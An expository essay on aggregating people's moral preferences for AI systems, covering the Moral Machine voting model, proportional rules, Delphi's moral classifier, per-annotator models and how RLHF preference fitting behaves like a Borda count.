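Another problem with averaging people's estimates of how likely an act is to be wrong is that the result can depend on whether they average before or after learning new evidence, when the order should not matter. In another of Hedden's examples, one person thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that E is true and a 5 per cent chance that E and H are both true, while a second person's figures are 75 and 60 per cent. If they both learn that E is true, their probabilities for H become 20 and 80 per cent, which average 50. If they average their original figures before learning E, they get 50 per cent for E and 32.5 per cent for both, so the group's probability for H after learning E is 65 per cent.

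The obvious difficulty with Hedden's view is that people may not know what the group's evidence is, or what it supports, whereas they can easily count votes. He replies that what a group ought to believe is a separate question from which procedure it should use. Voting rules are fallible ways of finding out what the evidence supports, and we need data on how well they work. He cites election studies that found few cycles in practice and showed that most common rules, apart from plurality, usually agree. There is much less research on how often majorities make inconsistent judgements. If a conclusion depended on two premises and every combination of answers were equally likely, the majority of three judges would be inconsistent in 6 cases out of 64, but real judges don't answer at random.

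Hedden concedes that his view is less plausible for preferences, because few philosophers think that a set of reasons supports only one preference. His objection is therefore more serious for a vote on whether Dana acted wrongly, if that question has a correct answer, than for a vote on which film three friends should see.

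## A voting model learned from the Moral Machine survey

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, describes the first complete system in which models of people's moral values vote, as Conitzer and colleagues had suggested. The system chooses what a self-driving car should do when its brakes have failed and every available action will harm somebody.

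The data came from the Moral Machine website. In each session, a visitor saw 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes, and chose the one they preferred. For example, a car might stay on course and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill pedestrians. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person.

The model represents each outcome with 23 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another records whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Twenty features count the victims of each type, such as girls, elderly men, female doctors and dogs, and the last gives the total number of victims.

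The system works in four steps:

1. People choose between pairs of options.
2. An algorithm uses each person's choices to fit a model of that person's preferences.
3. The system averages these models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, the system uses the averaged model to generate ballots on the available options and applies a voting rule.

The car reaches the fourth step, the vote, only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do. Noothigattu and colleagues included the third step because a car has only a fraction of a second to decide, too little time to consult 1.3 million models.

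### Estimating one person's coefficients

The model of each person is a weighted sum. If an option has features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and the person's coefficients are β = (β₁, …, β_d), the option's average utility for that person is

β·x = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d.

People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds random noise to each utility. The noise has a normal distribution with a variance of ½, which makes the probability that the person chooses x over z equal to Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the person chose xⱼ over zⱼ in comparison j, the log-likelihood of all their answers is

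L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β·(xⱼ − zⱼ)).

The algorithm looks for the coefficients that make L(β) as large as possible.

Suppose the only feature is the number of survivors, and a person makes three choices. They choose the option with two more survivors in the first case, one more in the second, and one fewer in the third. The likelihood of these answers is Φ(2β)Φ(β)Φ(−β), which is highest when β is about 0.48. The model then predicts that this person would choose an option with two more survivors 83 per cent of the time.

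If the same person had chosen more survivors every time, increasing β would always make their answers more likely, so the likelihood would have no maximum. The same problem arises often when each person gives about 14 answers and the model has 23 coefficients, because some set of coefficients will often fit all the answers perfectly. The size of the coefficients then depends on when the software stops, or on whether the modeller adds a penalty for large values. This affects the third step, because people with larger coefficients have more influence on the average.

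Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for an accurate model of one person. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that everyone's coefficients come from a common distribution, so each person's answers also help estimate everyone else's coefficients. This improved predictions on the Moral Machine data and should also make extreme coefficients less common.

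A large coefficient may also mean only that somebody answers consistently, not that they care a lot. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar objection to a kidney exchange system by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 people to compare eight types of patient and gave each type a weight based on how often people would choose it. If people choose a young patient over an old one nine times in ten, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much. The objection seems right, but it also counts against treating the Moral Machine coefficients as measures of how much people care.

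### Why the voting rule makes no difference

The third step gives everyone's coefficients equal weight:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N)/N,

where βᵢ is now the whole list of coefficients for person i. For any menu, the averaged model implies a probability for each ranking of the options, and the system treats these probabilities as shares of the ballots. It would then have to choose a voting rule, and reasonable rules can elect different options from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't cause a serious disagreement here, using a condition they call *swap dominance*.

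Option X swap-dominates option Y if every ranking that puts X above Y has at least as large a share of the ballots as the same ranking with X and Y exchanged. One of their examples has three options:

| Ranking with X above Y | Share | Ranking with X and Y exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 35% | Y, X, Z | 35% |
| X, Z, Y | 10% | Y, Z, X | 10% |
| Z, X, Y | 10% | Z, Y, X | 0% |

X swap-dominates Y and also beats Y by pairwise majority (55 to 45) and by the Borda count. Under plurality rule they tie, with 45 per cent of first places each. In the hospital's three ballots for the ventilator, no patient swap-dominates another. For instance, A doesn't swap-dominate B, because one ballot ranks the patients B, C, A and none ranks them A, C, B.

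The proof requires the voting rule to be neutral, meaning that it treats the options alike, and monotonic, meaning that moving a winner up a ballot never makes it lose or makes a losing option win. Suppose that X swap-dominates Y, but such a rule elects Y and not X. Wherever a ranking with X above Y has a larger share than the same ranking with X and Y exchanged, we move Y up to just below X on the surplus ballots. Y still wins and X still loses. We then move X down to where Y was. Lowering a losing option can't make it win, so X still loses. But the new profile is the original one with X and Y exchanged, and Y won the original, so a neutral rule must now elect X, which contradicts X losing.

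The option with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others, because the noise is the same for every option. Let X and Y have average utilities μ_X ≥ μ_Y, and take any two utility levels u > v. Then

uμ_X + vμ_Y ≥ vμ_X + uμ_Y,

and for normal noise this implies that X is at least as likely to have utility u while Y has v as the other way round. Every ranking with X above Y is therefore at least as likely as its exchanged version.

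Under every monotonic and neutral rule, including plurality and the Borda count, the option with the highest β̄·x therefore wins, though perhaps in a tie. The car can calculate this value for each option and choose the highest without holding a vote.

The choice also doesn't depend on the menu, since removing a losing option doesn't change the scores of the others. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this for the Borda count, which can depend on the menu when ballots are arbitrary. They regard it as an advantage, because a car that faces different menus could otherwise make glaringly inconsistent choices. But it also means that the model can't reproduce the behavior of Sen's polite guest, who takes the medium piece of cake only when a bigger one is available.

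### The average settles the disagreement

The ballots in the fourth step all come from a single model, not from 1.3 million people, and they differ only because of the noise. Averaging across people has already removed their disagreements, so there are no cycles and the voting rules all give the same result.

Suppose five people must choose between X and Y, which differ only in that X has one unit of a feature that Y lacks. Three people have a coefficient of 1 for this feature, and two have a coefficient of −3. The average coefficient is (3 × 1 + 2 × −3)/5 = −0.6, so the averaged model chooses Y. But the first three people would each choose X with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, and the other two with probability Φ(−3) ≈ 0.001. The mean of the five probabilities is about 0.505, which narrowly favours X.

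| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the coefficients | Y |
| Average the choice probabilities | X, by 50.5 to 49.5 |
| Hold a majority vote | X, by 3 to 2 |
| Let one person, drawn at random, decide | X, with a 60 per cent chance |

The system is therefore closer to the weighted sum that Wedgwood and Harsanyi describe than to a vote. Choosing Y makes sense if the coefficient of −3 means the choice matters three times as much to the two people with that coefficient. If it means only that they answered more consistently, they have no claim to extra influence, and the system should probably choose X, which the majority prefers.

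Ariel Procaccia, who worked on the original system, has since helped analyse averaging as one of several ways to combine preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's coefficients measure what that person gains or loses. They compare each person's welfare under a model with their welfare if a coin toss settled every choice. In the five-person example, if the model chooses X with probability p, a person with coefficient θ gains θ(p − ½) relative to the coin toss. When the model always chooses Y, three people lose 0.5 each and the other two gain 1.5 each, for a total gain of 1.5, which is the highest total any value of p can give. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, following the average always maximizes total welfare.

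Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to limit the harm to individuals or groups. Suppose that nobody in the example may lose more than 0.25. The model then has to choose X at least a quarter of the time, and the best total gain falls to 0.75. For more realistic models with many features, they summarize a model's effects in a list of numbers called its *impact*. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these numbers, so they can find the best impact within the limits and then work back to the coefficients that produce it.

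Averaging also rewards exaggeration. One of the three people could make the average positive by reporting a coefficient of 5 instead of 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two other methods are strategy-proof. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice, counting only which option each person prefers, and the other is to follow one person drawn at random.

### How often the average and the vote agree

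Noothigattu and colleagues first tested their system on simulated people, whose true coefficients they knew. In the basic version, 20 people compared options with 10 features, and the system then had to choose among five options. The correct answer was the option that would win a Borda count based on the true coefficients. With coefficients learned from 30 comparisons per person, the same vote chose the correct option 84.3 per cent of the time. With 100 comparisons, this rose to 92.4 per cent. They also varied the number of people, options and features one at a time:

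| Simulation | 30 comparisons each | 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 people | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The survey had slightly more features than the hardest of these simulations and fewer than half as many comparisons per person. But it had far more people, which should help, since doubling the number of people improved the results.

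In a separate simulation, the researchers gave the system the true coefficients and tested only the averaging. With enough people, the averaged model chose the Borda winner 93.9 per cent of the time.

To estimate what a vote among all the models learned from the survey would choose, the researchers repeatedly picked a person at random and drew a ranking from that person's model, then applied the Borda count to these rankings. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model chose the same option as this sampled vote 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

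These results are evidence that averaging is a good shortcut for a vote among the learned models. They aren't evidence that the learned models match the people. The researchers couldn't check that in the same way, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen together in a new dilemma. The results also don't test whether the chosen option is morally right, since averaging and voting could agree every time and still pick the wrong option.

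The agreement may also be high because most of the test dilemmas weren't controversial. Chandak, Goel and Peters found in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) that dilemmas drawn at random from the same domain usually produce very similar preferences across countries. When people agree, almost any method of combining their preferences gives the same answer, so a more demanding test would use dilemmas on which large groups disagree.

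### Minorities under averaging

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study such disagreements mathematically. They model a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same preferences. Each person reports a list of coefficients, represented as an arrow of length 1. The wider the angle between the two groups' arrows, the more often the groups disagree. They disagree about roughly half of all dilemmas at 90 degrees and all of them at 180 degrees.

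The average is an arrow somewhere between these two. The share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30 per cent, this gives the following results when everyone is truthful:

| Share of dilemmas in dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
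| One half | 26% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30 per cent of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups' views diverge. Feffer and colleagues consider this unfair. Averaging the coefficients is still better for the minority than a majority vote on each dilemma, in which it would lose every dispute. Taking the median of each coefficient would have the same effect as a majority vote.

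The minority does worse if people misreport their preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true preferences. So if the two groups reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. But no such equilibrium exists if, for example, the minority is 30 per cent and the groups disagree about more than roughly 86 per cent of dilemmas.

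Strategic answers were probably rare in the Moral Machine survey. The website was built to study how people make these decisions, so visitors had little reason to expect a car to follow their answers. People would have more reason to answer strategically if a carmaker announced that it would use the next survey to program its cars.

Setting the length of every arrow to 1 also affects the result. In the original system the lengths vary, which is why the two people with a coefficient of −3 outweighed the three with a coefficient of 1. A minority whose members answer very consistently can therefore win more than its share, and so can people who answer consistently on purpose to gain influence.

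Feffer and colleagues point out that following one person chosen at random would avoid both problems. Nobody would have a reason to lie, and a minority of 30 per cent would win 30 per cent of the disputes. But economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, especially in important decisions. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can fully reconcile conflicting values, and recommend that people also have opportunities to discuss those values.

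### Taking turns over many decisions

Chandak and colleagues propose to protect minorities by considering a series of decisions together. They keep the voters' models separate and use each one to approve options in every round. If 30 per cent of the voters agree on an option in every round, their option should be chosen in at least about 30 per cent of the rounds.

One rule that achieves this is *proportional approval voting*. A voter's first approved decision is worth 1 point, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on, and the rule picks the series of decisions with the most points overall. Suppose that three people always approve only X and two always approve only Y, over five rounds. Choosing X every time gives

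3 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕) = 6.85 points.

Choosing X three times and Y twice gives

3 × (1 + ½ + ⅓) + 2 × (1 + ½) = 8.5 points,

which is the highest possible total. Ordinary approval voting would choose X in all five rounds.

Proportional approval voting requires making the decisions for all rounds together, which is impossible for a car because its future dilemmas are unknown. Chandak and colleagues also study sequential Phragmén, which works one round at a time but gives groups a weaker guarantee.

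The researchers tested these rules on the Moral Machine data with countries as voters. They trained a model for each of 197 countries on its residents' answers and, for comparison, one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. They ran 100 rounds with 100 options each, chosen to produce a lot of disagreement. Each country's model approved its favourite option. The combined model made the same choice as approval voting in 84 per cent of rounds. All five rules designed for proportionality spread satisfaction more equally among the countries, and the least satisfied countries did better under them.

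This is some evidence that training one model on everybody's answers favours the most common opinions, even when every group supplies the same amount of data. But the experiment doesn't directly test the system of Noothigattu and colleagues, because the combined model was not an average of the separate models' coefficients. Giving each country one vote also makes a country with a few hundred thousand people count as much as one with a billion. Chandak and colleagues describe the experiment as small and warn that it doesn't show such models are ready for use.

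Proportional rules didn't necessarily reduce overall satisfaction by much. When Chandak and colleagues applied the rules to ballots from American elections in California and Colorado, proportional approval voting distributed satisfaction more equally than approval voting, with almost the same average. However, no proportional rule in this setting can be strategy-proof.

Taking turns seems fair when the voters have a stake in the decisions, as when members of a university department with different research interests vote on whom to hire each year. It is harder to defend for self-driving cars. If two cars face the same dilemma on different days, a proportional rule may spare the pedestrians in one case and the passengers in the other, because it was a different group of voters' turn to win. The people who die on the second day gain nothing from the first day's win by voters who share their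 views.

### Voting on food donations

The charity 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh matches donated food with organizations such as food pantries. Lee and colleagues, including Noothigattu and Procaccia, built a voting model for it called WeBuildAI. Hundreds of organizations could receive each donation. The voters are donors, recipient organizations, the volunteers who transport the food, and the charity's staff.

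According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Lee and colleagues learned a utility function for each of 18 stakeholders. It used eight features:

- the travel time between donor and recipient
- the size of the recipient organization
- access to food in its neighbourhood
- the neighbourhood's median household income
- its poverty rate
- the number of weeks since the organization's last donation
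- the number of donations it received in the last three months
- whether the type of donation is common or uncommon.

This system corrects several weaknesses of the Moral Machine model. The voters know the subject, and many answered up to 100 comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues report that the models predict a person's choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. The features are also less contentious than a victim's gender or profession, which many people think should not affect who lives.

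It also holds a real vote. It has so few voters that their models need not be averaged, and Feffer and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues combine the stakeholders' preferences with a Borda count. Large coefficients give a person no extra influence, because they affect only how that person's model ranks the organizations. Disagreement between the voters remains until the count, but the problems that voting theory predicts remain too. Adding an organization to the list could change the winner, and a stakeholder could gain by answering the comparisons strategically.

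Two of the eight features also let the organizations take turns without a proportional voting rule. If stakeholders give weight to the time since the last donation, an organization that has just received food will rank lower next time. This spreads food among recipients, but it doesn't spread influence among voters. If a majority of stakeholders cares mainly about travel time and a minority about poverty, the majority may still determine the outcome every week.

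### How people choose who gets a kidney

Both systems assume that a weighted sum of features describes a person's moral judgement reasonably well. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues examined this assumption by interviewing 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Three of the researchers, Vincent Conitzer, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, had also worked on the 2017 proposal to let models of people's values vote.

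The participants imagined they were on a hospital committee, chose between two patients in three comparisons, and explained each choice. The descriptions gave six features of each patient, including the years of life the patient would gain, the number of dependents and the time on the waiting list. Two of the comparisons were the same for everyone. In one, 14 of the 20 participants chose the first patient, and in the other, 12 did.

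Some of what the participants said supports a weighted sum. Several gave each patient points for their advantages. When the researchers described five possible strategies, many said that weighting features and adding them up came closest to what they did, although they couldn't state their exact weights. But 10 of the 20 applied thresholds to features or transformed them in other ways that a simple weighted sum doesn't capture, and some gave a feature more or less weight depending on the other features.

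| How a participant used a feature | What the model would need |
|---|---|
| Having dependents matters, but not how many | A feature that is 1 if the patient has dependents and 0 otherwise |
| Dependents matter only if they are young | A feature that combines dependents with their age |
| Waiting time matters more when the patients are similar in other ways | Information about both patients at once |

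Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a linear model only has to be linear in the features the modeller chooses, so the modeller can add a threshold or a combination as a new feature. This answers the first two cases, but a modeller who adds a feature for every threshold and combination will have to ask people many more questions. In the simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues, increasing the number of features from 10 to 20 reduced accuracy after 30 comparisons from 84.3 to 74.6 per cent.

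Adding features doesn't solve the third case, because whether the patients are similar isn't a fact about either patient alone. One participant looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than three years, and that more dependents count in a patient's favour:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
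|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 2 |
| F | 12 | 1 |
| G | 14 | 0 |

E and F are close, so this participant would choose E, who has more dependents. For the same reason, they would choose F over G. But G would gain four more years than E, which is not close, so they would choose G over E. These choices form a cycle, like those of May's students, so no utility function can reproduce them, however many features it uses. A model fitted to this person's answers would treat at least one of the three choices as noise.

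Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about which features were relevant, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. These figures may overstate how unstable people's views are, since the researchers took two of the comparisons from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the inconsistency in people's answers to cancel out when the system combines them. That is plausible for careless mistakes, but less so when somebody revises a judgement after thinking about the reasons for it, because a model fitted to all their answers gives the old judgement as much weight as the new one.

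Keswani and colleagues conclude that a model of moral judgement should match a particular person's reasoning as well as their choices. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight, and several said a person should make the final decision. There is usually time for a person to do so in a hospital, but not when a car's brakes have failed, so people would have to review the car's model in advance.

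## Classifiers trained on many people's moral judgements

The Moral Machine system fitted a separate model to each person and then averaged the models. Most systems that learn from human judgements instead train a single model on everybody's answers at once. The training procedure then determines how people's disagreements are resolved, so it acts as a voting rule even if the designers never chose one.

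Conitzer and colleagues proposed a classifier that would learn from lists of morally relevant features, but a classifier can also learn from cases described in ordinary language. For each case, it outputs a probability for every label, and training adjusts it to raise the probability of the labels people gave. Researchers then test it on cases they left out of the training.

### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI put a moral classifier called Delphi online in October 2021. A user types an action, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi replies with a verdict, in this case "it's bad". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed studying many people's judgements of particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them.

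Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. It combines four earlier datasets, one of which supplied about 1.5 million of the judgements. The people who made them were mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States. For most questions, Delphi learns to give both a class (positive, negative or "discretionary", meaning up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". The researchers started from a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already learned to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgement often depends on facts, such as the danger of touching an electric socket with a coin.

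Delphi can change its verdict when the description changes. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8 per cent on unseen examples from the Norm Bank. In their human evaluation of 1,000 examples, three crowdworkers assessed each answer and the majority decided whether it was plausible. General-purpose language models did worse:

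| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.4% |
| GPT-3 | 60.2% |

Part of the gap may come from familiarity with the Norm Bank's labelling. At most 30 examples improved GPT-3's score by more than 22 percentage points, and so few are unlikely to have taught it much about morality. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only 0.1 per cent of the data. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to how well current language models classify moral cases.

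For two-way accuracy, the researchers merged "positive" with "discretionary" because the boundary between good and merely acceptable actions is often unclear. This made the test more lenient, so a high score shows that Delphi can usually identify what its annotators would condemn, but not that it can distinguish a duty from an optional action.

### Where Delphi goes wrong

Visitors to the website soon found verdicts that few people would defend. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and rated it unacceptable only at $15 billion. Users could also get verdicts approving of racism and genocide. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later required users to accept conditions before asking a question.

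Other Delphi verdicts were inconsistent. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts. Its developers, quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, give the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though an emergency might.

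To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 kinds of people, producing 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was about 6 per cent for groups defined by wealth or social class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the errors therefore probably occurred because Delphi treated the sentences as descriptions of the world, in which poor people often can't exercise their rights.

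The researchers then paid people to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the website, many about race and gender, and trained a new version on the corrections as well. Disagreement fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. This added more judgements on the topics where Delphi did badly, so the result still depended on what the new annotators thought. Delphi also judged eating with the left hand in India to be normal, although many people there consider it unclean, and more labels from Americans are unlikely to fix that.

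### Pooled labels are a majority vote

Suppose that 60 of 100 people label an act wrong and the other 40 label it permissible. If a classifier gives the act a probability q of being wrong, the usual measure of its error on these labels is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this function, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero when q = 0.6, so a classifier that fits the labels well outputs 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it returns the majority's label, and with a threshold of 0.9, it condemns an act only if at least 90 per cent of people would. This is a collective threshold rule of the kind that Dong and colleagues study, except that the classifier can also estimate the vote on acts that nobody has labelled.

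Choosing the most probable of three labels is plurality rule. If 35 per cent of people call an act good, 25 per cent call it discretionary and 40 per cent call it bad, the classifier returns "bad", although 60 per cent of people consider the act permissible. Merging "good" and "discretionary" before the count would reverse the verdict.

The output of 0.6 estimates the share of people who would condemn the act, not the probability that the act is wrong. Inferring the second from the first would require further premises, such as those of Condorcet's jury theorem. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on crowdworkers' judgements is susceptible to the workers' shared prejudices. Collecting more labels from the same population only makes the estimate of that population's opinion more precise.

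Developers often train the classifier on only the majority's label for each case. An act condemned by 51 per cent of people then gets the same label as one condemned by 99 per cent, and the classifier's probability represents how likely a majority is to condemn the act. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that this practice treats disagreement as noise and silences minorities, particularly on questions about toxicity or safety where there may be no universal truth.

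### One model for each annotator

A developer can instead predict each person's label and then take the vote. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran tested this on 27,665 social media posts in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021). Eighteen annotators had labelled posts as hate speech or not, but most posts had only about three labels each.

The majority label for a post can depend on which annotators saw it. Suppose that 10 of the 18 annotators would call a post hateful. If three annotators were drawn at random, the majority would label it not hateful about 41 per cent of the time. Two nearly identical posts can therefore easily get different labels, even if every annotator is consistent.

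The researchers compared four designs, all based on the same language model:

- The baseline learned only the majority labels.
- The ensemble consisted of 18 separate models, one for each annotator, whose predictions were put to a vote.
- The multi-label model had a single final layer that predicted all 18 annotators' labels, followed by a vote.
- The multi-task model shared most of its layers but had a separate final layer for each annotator, again followed by a vote.

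They scored each design on how well it predicted the majority label. Precision is the share of posts the model labelled hateful that also had a hateful majority label. Recall is the share of posts with a hateful majority label that the model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 |
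| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Training a separate model for each annotator made the results worse. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a good model. The multi-task design avoids this problem because it uses every annotator's labels to train the shared layers, which learn what the posts mean. The final layers learn how the annotators differ.

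The advantage was less clear on a second dataset, in which 82 annotators labelled emotions in Reddit comments. The multi-task model did better than the baseline on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four, but the ranges of the results still largely overlapped. Modelling individuals evidently requires many labels from each person, as it did in the Moral Machine survey.

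The individual predictions can also help identify cases where the majority vote may be wrong. On the hate speech data, the predicted votes were much more divided when the multi-task model got the majority label wrong. Their variance, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.170 for wrong predictions and 0.049 for correct ones. A developer could send the divided cases to a person instead of issuing a verdict. A model trained on majority labels also gives probabilities, but in this experiment they corresponded less closely to real disagreement.

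Neither dataset contains moral verdicts, although judging whether a post dehumanizes somebody is close to one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes an intermediate approach by grouping annotators who tend to agree. It reports low agreement on the Reddit emotions, with a score of 0.27, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Grouping could help with annotators who have labelled few cases, but it may hide the views of people who don't fit any group.

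### Pooled comparisons are a Borda count

Developers of chatbots usually ask people to compare answers rather than label them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. An algorithm fits a single utility function u to all of their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses with high utility. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing x over y is

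σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If people disagree, no single utility function u can represent them all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted utilities then rank the options by Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any utility.

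This is because the best-fitting model predicts that each option will win as many comparisons as it actually won. (The theorem includes a small penalty on large utilities, which doesn't change the order.) Raising an option's utility raises its predicted wins, so options with more wins must have higher utilities. If each person is equally likely to judge each pair, an option's share of wins is its Borda count, rescaled.

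In an example profile, three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The fitted utilities are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first, as it does under the Borda count.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
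| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although three of the five prefer A. It has plenty of data about this pair, but it can't fit all three percentages with only one utility for each option.

The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the developers ask about A and B exactly twice as often as about each of the other pairs, the best fit gives A and B the same utility. If they ask more often than that, A comes first. People's preferences are the same in every case, so whoever decides which questions to ask can influence the verdict. Annotators can influence it too, because the Borda count gives them an incentive to misreport their preferences.

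Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare the fitted utilities with people's average utilities. In their example, most students who use a chatbot for help with college applications come from high-income families. These students slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor families, while the others need the information badly. If 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit of utility from seeing it and 20 per cent gain 20, the average gain is 3.2 units. But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

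Except for some unusual distributions, the two rankings agree if people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. This roughly requires every option to be equally controversial, which is unlikely in moral questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm that always returns the same utilities for the same comparisons is guaranteed to rank the options correctly by average utility, however many comparisons it receives. A system that follows averages may cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, so they don't conclude that averages are always better.

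### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity: if everybody prefers x to y, x gets more points. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that even this can fail when the utility has to be a weighted sum of features. They consider two conditions:

- *Pareto optimality*: the model respects unanimous preferences, as in Arrow's weak Pareto condition.
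- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority preferences form a ranking that some weighted sum can produce, the model returns that ranking.

They prove that the standard way of fitting a weighted sum can violate both conditions, even when it uses everyone's complete rankings. This holds for a wide class of convex error measures, including the one used in the Bradley–Terry model.

A smaller example than the one in their proof shows the problem. Suppose three people give two features the coefficients 1 and 4, while two others give them −1 and 0.

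| Option | First feature | Second feature | Score for the three | Score for the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All five people prefer S to R. If all pairs are compared equally often, the best-fitting coefficients are about 0.19 and 0.13. The score of S is then about −0.001, so the model ranks R above S, contrary to everyone's preference. Its ranking also does not match the majority's, which is P, Q, S, R.

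The five people agree about S for different reasons. The three like its second feature enough to accept the loss on the first, while the two dislike the first feature. In the fitted model, these opposite views of the first feature partly cancel out, so the coefficients match neither group's. Because S and R are so similar, ranking them in the wrong order worsens the overall fit only slightly.

Ge and colleagues emphasize that their results are theoretical. Real reward models are large neural networks, which can represent much more than a weighted sum of two features. The theorem applies to them only if we treat all layers but the last as fixed and the last layer's inputs as the features. Real models may therefore violate unanimous preferences less often, but their flexibility is also limited, and developers don't normally check for such violations.

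Training only on which option each majority prefers can ensure pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only majority preferences and returns a weighted sum must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They propose another rule that meets both conditions. It counts how many other options each option beats by pairwise majority, then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option with the highest count that can take the next place. At every step, it excludes rankings that contradict a unanimous preference or that no weighted sum can produce. In the example, P beats three options, Q two, S one and R none, so the rule returns P, Q, S, R.

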